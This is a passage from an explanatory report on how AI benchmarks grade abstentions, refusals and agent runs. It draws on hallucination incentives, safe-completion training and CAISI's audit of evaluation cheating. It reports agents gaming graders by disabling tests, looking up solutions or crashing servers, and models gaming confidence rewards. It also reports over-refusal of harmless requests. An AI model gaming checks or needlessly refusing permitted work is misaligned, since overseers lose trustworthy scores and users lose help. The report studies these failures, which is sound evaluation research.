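Astra's two scores come from the same model, games and formula, so nearly all of the gap must come from how the harness handles memory. The Provider Adapter adds both retained reasoning and compaction, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Astra scored lower with the Standard harness because the task was harder, not because a grader rejected valid solutions. In both conditions, the game correctly recorded which levels Astra finished and how many actions it used.

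Comparing scores across the two conditions exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. This is still very large, so the memory limit did not hide the progress between these two models.

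The limit also doesn't seem to lower stronger models' scores more. Under the Standard harness, Sol kept about 35% of its score with memory intact, and Astra kept about 63%. The comparison is rough because Sol's figures come from OpenAI's runs on the public games, which are easier than the private ones according to the Foundation's April paper and harder than the semi-private set according to ARC Prize's later testing policy. Astra's score with memory is also so close to 100% that it may understate what the model can do. The models that scored below 1% at launch have no paired scores, so we can't tell whether the limit was hiding differences between them.

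On the day it published Astra's scores, the Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It had said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove this, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Results since September

The gap has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results that the Foundation released on 4 December.

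| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The OpenAI and Google models are 2.5 points apart with their own memory systems but 20.5 points apart without them. A uniform harness treats every model identically, but some models depend more than others on what it removes. The Standard score partly measures how well a model keeps notes, which is fair to test if readers know the score includes this.

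Only the stricter condition, the Standard harness, still leaves much room for scores to improve. OpenAI's flagship gained 7.6 points on it between September and December, but only 0.1 on the Provider Adapter, where it had almost nothing left to gain. Scores with outside harnesses may also be close to the maximum. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness Strands makes, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands ran that test itself, presumably on the public games, since outsiders have no access to the private ones.

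The competition on the fully private games has different rules. Entrants may build systems specifically for the benchmark, but must make them open source and able to run offline. Tufa Labs, whose brute-force program won the 2025 trial, also won this competition, with 72.56%. Alexis Fox, who co-wrote the Duke harness, won the competition for research papers with her colleagues. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

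## Question tests that count "I don't know" as a wrong answer

Most question tests use accuracy-only grading, which awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an invented fact, so a system that doesn't know an answer can only gain by guessing. Suppose two systems know the same 60 answers on a test of 100 questions with four options each. If one guesses on the other 40, it gets about ten right and scores about 70, while the one that abstains scores 60.

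Whether the grader has misjudged the second system depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure how many facts a system has learned, zero is a fair mark for an abstention, and the ten lucky guesses are false acceptances. If the aim is to measure how far people can trust its answers, the abstentions are acceptable behaviour that the grader marks as failure.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use this incentive to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods as fact. They give a proof, which they call trivial, that abstaining never gives the best expected score under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer always has a chance of being right. They also examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.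 Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, might still rate it below a fair answer that contains false statements. They conclude that developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess, though they infer this from the incentives and did not measure it.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model gets as many right and as few wrong as possible, but accuracy is often the headline figure. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing OpenAI's paper on the subject, compares two of the company's smaller models.

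| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

A later experiment suggests that o4-mini led only because it guessed more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the prompt explained that only correct answers earned credit and told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its abstentions fell from 63.2%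 to 1.5%, but fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

This comes close to a penalty for growth in the strict sense. The newer model knew slightly more but scored lower on the same questions because it held back answers that would mostly have been wrong. OpenAI has an interest in pointing this out, since its newer model looked worse on accuracy. But it still released that model, so developers can choose not to follow accuracy scores.

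### A penalty tied to confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the system, as part of each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If the system's answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when q is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5, three at t = 0.75 and nine at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) Setting t to zero restores accuracy-only grading.

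For example, on a 100-question test with t = 0.75, a system that answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. A second system that gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 40 scores 55 − 5 × 3 = 40. Accuracy alone would put the first system ahead, by 60% to 55%. But the first system gave 40 more answers than the second and got only five more right, a success rate of 12.5% on the additional answers. The second system therefore scores higher at any threshold above 12.5%.

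Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose using such penalties on the main AI benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, and not just on separate tests for hallucination. They also propose stating the penalty in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a system has to guess how cautious the grader wants it to be, and no system can be best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, the system can adjust how readily it guesses on each question.

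A system that adjusts correctly shows what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so a system is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Humanity's Last Exam reports this kind of calibration error next to accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

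Penalties also increase the effect of errors in the answer key. If 10% of the key is wrong and t = 0.9, so that each answer marked wrong loses 9 points, a system that answers all 100 questions correctly has an expected score of 90 − 10 × 9 = 0, the same as if it had answered none.

### Rankings when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis runs a test that gives wrong answers a lower score than abstentions. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis tells models in the prompt that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Anthropic used the same "net score" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

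At the test's launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but the highest main score, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The rankings by accuracy and net score still differ. As of 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, at 54 to Fable's 46. The published rates imply that Fable got 68% right and 22% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the same answers would give Fable a score of about 2 and Carbon about 45. Fable would lead at any threshold below about 0.35. These scores are only illustrations, because either model might answer differently if told that the penalty had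 changed.

### Objections to the threshold

The comparison between Fable and Carbon shows that the choice of the threshold t can determine which model ranks higher. That choice is a value judgement, and a benchmark with a fixed t applies the same judgement to every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They had conceded in 2025 that the thresholds might be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", but argued that stating them makes the grading objective. An evaluator can avoid choosing one threshold by reporting scores at several, but a leaderboard with a single ranking still has to choose.

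A second objection is that excessive abstention can be mistaken for caution. A system that answered nothing would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the AA-Omniscience launch results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no model came close to answering nothing, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. There may be a milder version of the problem now. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, with wrong answers making up 4% of the responses that were not fully correct. But it is not among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on roughly half or more.

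The score can't show whether a model could have correctly answered the questions it declined. *CalibraRL*, a 2026 paper on training models to express appropriate confidence, reports how often a model that said "I don't know" in one attempt answered the same question correctly in its other attempts. A high rate would suggest that the abstention was unnecessary. The SimpleQA experiment offers a similar check, because the researchers had GPT-5-mini guess where it would otherwise have abstained. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so most of its abstentions were justified at any of the proposed thresholds above zero.

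Some users also want a best guess. A programmer can run a doubtful fix and see whether it works, and Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that attempts are useful when coding new features, even if they might fail. A test could allow for this by setting the confidence threshold t to zero, but people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated penalties are more realistic in this respect. The most useful answer may also be "probably 1987, but check", which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

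### Whether models respond to the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring deducted one point for each error, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28, even though the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt mostly helped GPT-5 when it wasn't using the method, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18,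 compared with a rise from 0.28 to 0.30 when it was.

Smaller models seem to respond more to the wording of the prompt than to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A high abstention rate may therefore show only that the prompt offered abstention.

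Poor self-knowledge doesn't seem to be the only reason the models barely adjusted to the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on it when Moon told them how likely a proposed answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. These models are much weaker than the four in the *Nature* paper, which did adjust in the right direction.

Results from other experiments are also mixed. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. Moon reports that models in that study responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a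 correct answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o instead abstained too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded t. This system answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon set up the conversion on one set of questions and used it on another, the system could score worse than if it had abstained on every question.

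Training can change behaviour more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the threshold rule, cautions that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

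Training can also teach models to abstain at the wrong times. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some models learned to game a reward for accurate confidence by abstaining. The grader counted abstentions as wrong answers, and the models apparently abstained because being wrong with low confidence was an easy way to earn the reward.

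It is harder to tell whether penalties on public leaderboards have changed the models that developers release. The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, even though the latest version dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude 4.1 Opus, the first leader, got 36% right and about 31% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. So roughly half of the gain came from fewer wrong answers and half from more correct ones. Developers may have trained for this kind of score, but better training methods or a wish to satisfy customers could have had the same effect.

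## Safety tests that recognise only refusal or compliance

A refusal test checks whether a model turns down harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The designers label each request in advance, and a grader classifies each answer as a refusal or compliance. Refusal here means declining to help because of possible harm, not because the system doesn't know the answer or, as in the airline test, because a company's policy forbids it.

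Neither "refusal" nor "compliance" accurately describes an answer that gives general or protective information but leaves out the dangerous part. A model that learns to give such answers instead of refusing may therefore appear to have become less safe.

### Pairs of safe and unsafe requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for needless refusals with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and includes 200 harmful requests for contrast. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) with one about killing a person. The pairing detects both a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing.

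People graded the answers as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. An answer that only offered alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counted as a full refusal. Partial refusal meant any mixture of refusing and complying, including muddled answers. For example, when asked about killing time at an airport, a model first objected and then listed ways to pass the time. A careful answer that withheld one dangerous detail would get the same label.

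Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 classified only 5.6% of the same answers as partial refusals. Later work also scores partial refusals inconsistently. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a partial refusal of a harmless request as a failure when calculating its XSTest error rate, but counts safe partial compliance as a success on another benchmark, FalseReject.

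Researchers still use XSTest to measure needless refusals, as in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model safety, but newer tests supplement it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared XSTest with a test that generates new borderline prompts and found almost no relation between the two rankings of models (a rank correlation of −0.163, where 1 would mean identical rankings). This suggests that the two tests measure different aspects of needless refusal. Other new tests vary only the risk of a task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that also take images, adds safe completion as a third outcome instead of counting it as a needless refusal.

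### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained earlier models, such as o3, to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which seek information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 fully answered one version of a question about igniting fireworks and refused another, although both asked for the same information.

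OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, was part of GPT-5's development and has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives the safety policy for the relevant type of request and generates an example response. The response can answer directly, give high-level guidance without operational detail, or refuse while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe examples, and OpenAI trains the new model on the rest without the policy text.

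The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the policy gets s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The request still matters when the user clearly intends harm, because the policy then requires a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

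Suppose a bare refusal has a helpfulness score of h = 0.1 and a safety score of s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview has h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. A very helpful answer with a minor violation might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.6, for a reward of 0.54, which is below the overview's but well above the refusal's. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the scores lets helpfulness compensate for a small violation. How much this matters depends on how far the safety score drops for borderline answers.

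### One request under two graders

Suppose a user asks, "What are the most effective methods car thieves use?" OpenAI's policy allows only a broad overview of commonly known methods. An AI model could refuse outright. It could explain that thieves look for unlocked cars and keys left inside, mention that some exploit weaknesses in keyless entry, and recommend a steering lock. Or it could give working instructions for stealing a particular model of car. The table shows how a refusal-only grader and one that follows OpenAI's published rubric would probably mark each answer.

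| Answer | Refusal-only, request labelled harmful | Refusal-only, request labelled harmless | Output-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Pass | Fail | Safe, helpfulness 1 of 4 |
| Overview with protective advice | Fail | Pass | Safe, helpfulness 3 of 4 |
| Working instructions | Fail | Pass | Unsafe |

The refusal-only grader gives the overview and the instructions the same mark, whichever label the designer chose. If the label is "harmful", both fail, and the overview is a false rejection by the standard of OpenAI's policy. If the label is "harmless", both pass, and the instructions are a false acceptance. If the overview also contained a sentence declining to give details, a grader that searches for refusal phrases might class it as a refusal, which would reverse its mark under either label.

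Scoring only refusal or compliance can make an improved model look worse. Weidener and colleagues score a model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refuses from the share of dual-use requests it refuses. The main score in *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of help with computer security, is the same calculation in another form. A model that refuses 80% of dual-use requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75. If its successor safely answers half of the dual-use requests that the older model refused, the score falls to 0.35, although the successor gives no additional harmful help. *CyberDualEval* partly addresses this with a separate threat score, which counts risky requests only where the model's help worked.

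It is unclear how often this happens. On the dual-use requests in RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help. Across all requests, the refusal rate was 30.2%, or 47.3% if partial help and unusable answers count as refusals. However, the judges recorded only that an answer had left something out, not whether the missing part was the dangerous one, so these figures don't show how many of the partial answers were safe.

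### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways too. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, generated four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

On harmless prompts, the experimental model with safe-completion training was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and slightly more helpful. On dual-use prompts, it was both safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, it was about as safe overall, but its helpfulness score was more than one point higher on the four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

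Much of the large rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts could come from better refusals, so the rise doesn't mean that the model helped people do harm. On the rubric, a bare refusal scores one point, an answer that teaches the user about safety scores two, and one that offers useful alternatives scores three. XSTest would still have counted the better refusals as full refusals.

The unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

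OpenAI also paid for a human review of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see its safety policy. They rated 90% of the experimental safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins. This is better evidence than the automatic grades, because people who haven't read the policy can't reward a model just for following it.

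### The case for counting refusals

Refusals are easy to recognise. Weidener and colleagues labelled 150 answers using both a program that searches for refusal phrases and a panel of three model judges, and the labels matched for 97.3% of the answers. The four mismatches were all hedged refusals that the program had missed. In the main experiment, the three judges each gave a different label to only 257 of 12,684 answers, and in all but one of those cases they disagreed mostly about the kind of refusal.

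If a test requires a model to refuse, the model's developer also can't defend a harmful answer by pointing to the warnings around it. Outsiders can apply the test to any company's model without knowing that company's safety policy, and the results are comparable as long as the prompts and the definition of refusal stay the same.

Simple counts have also been useful. After Röttger and colleagues published their early results on Llama 2, its developers removed the standing instructions that had made it refuse so often. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating dual-use requests from harmless ones, and no better at detecting the dual-use ones. It had become more restrictive, which a grader looking only for harmful answers would have missed.

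Röttger and colleagues themselves think it reasonable to accept some needless refusals if this makes a model significantly safer. Refusals can also be improved. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make them more explanatory and constructive while preserving a model's decisions about what to refuse.

### When a careful answer is still harmful

The main risk of grading the output is that a judge will accept an answer because it sounds cautious. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. On the ambiguous versions, the automatic judge rated 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. A high-level answer can leave out instructions and still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy.

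Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, such as explaining how to protect a car instead of how thieves defeat its locks. The judge rated only 19% of these answers unsafe. High-level answers may have done so badly partly because models used them for riskier requests, but the result is still a reason not to treat a lack of detail as proof of safety.

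Counting refusals would have missed these differences, because outright refusals of the ambiguous requests were so rare that Uppaal and colleagues left them out of their comparison. A grader that could only choose between refusal and compliance would have classed nearly all of the answers as compliance.

The judge was too lenient on ambiguous requests. Uppaal and colleagues had four computer science students rate 120 answers from one model. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's harm ratings averaged 0.71 points lower than the students' on ambiguous requests, but only 0.08 points lower on harmless and malicious ones. The judge was therefore least reliable on the requests that most need output-based grading. The students weren't specialists in the dangers involved, so their ratings aren't a definitive standard either.

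Other judges are too strict. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had marked 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe but missed only three of 186 unsafe ones. It judged the topic instead of what the answer said. A safe discussion of a dangerous subject is more likely to trigger this mistake than a refusal is, so such a judge would tend to penalise safe completions.

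Judges on the same test can also err in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Changing the judge could therefore raise or lower a model's safety score even if its answers stayed the same.

A judge may also refuse to grade. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude declined to score two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese-language test, regardless of the tested model's answers. The average covered only the other four, and the original report didn't mention the omission.

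Fixed rules and model judges can each catch errors that the other misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benefit may be smaller for refusal tests, because it is harder to write rules for harmful advice than for the planted errors, such as skipping a laboratory check.

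### How current system cards score these answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult conversations. This is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't violate OpenAI's policies. Both a safe overview and a bare refusal can pass, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore measures needless refusals separately and plots the two results together. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

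A safety rate alone can hide real progress. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety. When the score also counted helpfulness and gave unsafe answers zero, GPT-5.4 scored 0.56 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37.

OpenAI still uses refusal rates for tests in which the prompts are deliberate attempts to get harmful help. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of one set of computer-security prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is a better measure on these tests because the designers have already excluded most of the innocent requests that make a partial answer valuable.

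### A safer answer or a looser standard

OpenAI changed its policy as well as its training. The old policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". The same overview of car theft could therefore be forbidden under the old policy and allowed under the new one. A higher safety score under the new policy might reflect safer answers, a looser definition of safety, or both.

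Yuan and colleagues don't report how the same answers would have scored under the old policy. The definition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since human reviewers using their own standards still judged the newer models at least as safe. But OpenAI chose reviewers for their record on general professional tasks, and a non-specialist might not notice that a high-level biology answer reveals an important step.

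In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe. This may be a good trade if the severity ratings are right, but a developer could use the same argument to present a drop in safety as progress. A refusal count would at least have shown the additional failures without discounting them.

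A developer could settle much of this by grading the same answers under both policies and keeping a set of requests that a model should always refuse. Weidener and colleagues include 15 such requests, which have an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused them at least 95% of the time, while three almost never did. If a new model gives more partial answers elsewhere but still refuses all 15, it has probably become better at telling requests apart, but if it starts answering those too, it has become more permissive.

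## Agent tests in which a fixed rule exposed cheating

A list of requests that every model must refuse works because its designers decide in advance what is never acceptable. Tests of agents need similar limits. An agent that can run code and search the internet can often produce the required result without doing the task, and a grader that checks only the result will credit the agent with skills it hasn't shown.

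### CAISI's search of its own records

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past agent tests for runs that had succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman published the results in December 2025 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which divides the cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, an agent gets information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough of the same puzzle. In grader gaming, an agent exploits a gap in the automatic grader's checks to pass without doing what the evaluator wanted.

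The results cover SWE-bench Verified and two security tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player must break into or take apart software to find a secret string called a flag. In CVE-Bench, the agent is told which known security flaw to exploit on a test server. CAISI uses a private version of CVE-Bench with 15 tasks. The table's last column gives the share of all runs that succeeded by cheating, which CAISI presents as a minimum.

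| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only to satisfy the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

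These shares are averages over several models, so even a small one can hide a larger effect on a single model. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five gamed solutions, and o3 produced both looked-up ones. Gaming therefore added a full percentage point to o4-mini's score and nothing to the other models' scores, a difference large enough to reorder closely matched models.

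CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave them to reviewer models. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer received a rubric of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what did and didn't count, the run's score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10. CAISI averaged the ratings of several reviewers and counted a run as cheating only if the average was at least 5. People checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

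The reviewers at first flagged some honest solutions as cheating, particularly in puzzles where a flag could be hidden in many ways. They became more reliable once they were given the intended solution, but a reviewer that has one solution may be more likely to flag any other. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests starting with "overzealous" reviewers, for instance by having them flag every success that differs from the expected one. They would then flag unanticipated valid solutions along with the cheating, and people would have to check the flagged cases to tell them apart. Those checks can correct false accusations, but they can't find cheating that the reviewers missed.

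Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. In one Cybench analysis, all 14 models tried to guess a flag at least once, some of them in most of their attempts, and none ever guessed right. Models also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't affect their scores because the grader restores those files before marking. In both cases, a fixed check stopped the cheating from raising the score, and nobody had to read a transcript.

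### Whose intent counts

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the task works in practice, "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds in *Background* that whether a model cheated doesn't depend on whether it broke a stated rule, or on whether it understood or should have understood what the evaluator expected.

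The definition of cheating concerns what the score means, and it assigns no blame. If a tutor happens to set a pupil the real exam paper as practice, she has done nothing wrong, but her mark no longer shows what she can do. The definition can still seem unfair to the model, since in everyday speech someone who breaks no rule hasn't cheated. It can seem especially unfair here because CAISI found fault with its own instructions, which had not told agents that they couldn't look up walkthroughs on Cybench or that they had to use the named flaw on CVE-Bench.

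A more serious problem is that an evaluator could claim that any success she dislikes was contrary to her intent. The definition works well only when people agree on what the test is for, and they disagreed about that in the case of the airline workaround. To address this, CAISI advises evaluators to include in the instructions "all and only the rules" they mean to enforce, and then to enforce them.

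Enforcing the rules matters because, as NIST points out, loopholes effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. Suppose two agents each properly solve 60 of 100 tasks. On ten of the other 40, both notice a shortcut that the instructions forbid. One uses it, and the other reports that it couldn't do the tasks. A lenient grader gives them 70 and 60, while a grader that enforces the rule gives both 60. The share of failures that the lenient grader accepts (a in the earlier formula for the observed score) is 25% for the first agent and zero for the second. Anyone who chooses by the lenient grader's scores gets the less trustworthy agent, and a developer who trains for those scores will tend to produce more agents like it.

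The argument is weaker if the instructions don't mention the shortcut. In that case, the agent that avoids it has only guessed correctly what the evaluator wanted, and the two agents' scores partly measure how each one interprets incomplete rules.

### Crashing a server instead of exploiting its flaw

The grader for CVE-Bench checks the target server for specific effects, such as a new file or a failure to respond. In one task, the flaw being tested lets an attacker trap the server in an endless loop with a specially written request. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with data until it stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

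The server did crash, which is all some attackers want, so the run would have been a fair pass on a test of whether an agent can take a server down. But enough traffic will bring down many servers, whatever flaws their software has. The crash is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o understood this flaw, or that it could exploit one that exposes private data and leaves the server running. An official who took the score as a measure of skill at exploiting software flaws would overestimate the model.

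The shortcut also did not require an especially capable system. Several models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The relatively high figure of 4.8% is therefore due to badly built tasks at least as much as to the agents' ingenuity.

CAISI responded by making some rules stricter and others looser. An agent now fails if it causes the effect without exploiting the named flaw. The old instructions forbade agents to look up further information about a flaw, but the new ones let them download and study the target's source code, as human researchers often do. CAISI warns that a rule that blocks legitimate strategies also produces a misleading score. It now runs coding tests without internet access, but lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites, because it had seen them use the internet for honest purposes such as reading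 documentation.

The benchmark's creators have also revised it. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang write that they must stop agents from succeeding through shortcuts or through "legitimate paths that our evaluation doesn't capture". Apparently, some of the methods they wanted to block were honest but the grader couldn't assess them. Blocking these methods makes the score easier to interpret, but takes options away from an agent resourceful enough to find them.

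### Tests that contradict the task

CAISI's reviewers had to decide whether each success was what the evaluator had wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that decision by giving agents coding tasks that they shouldn't be able to pass without cheating.

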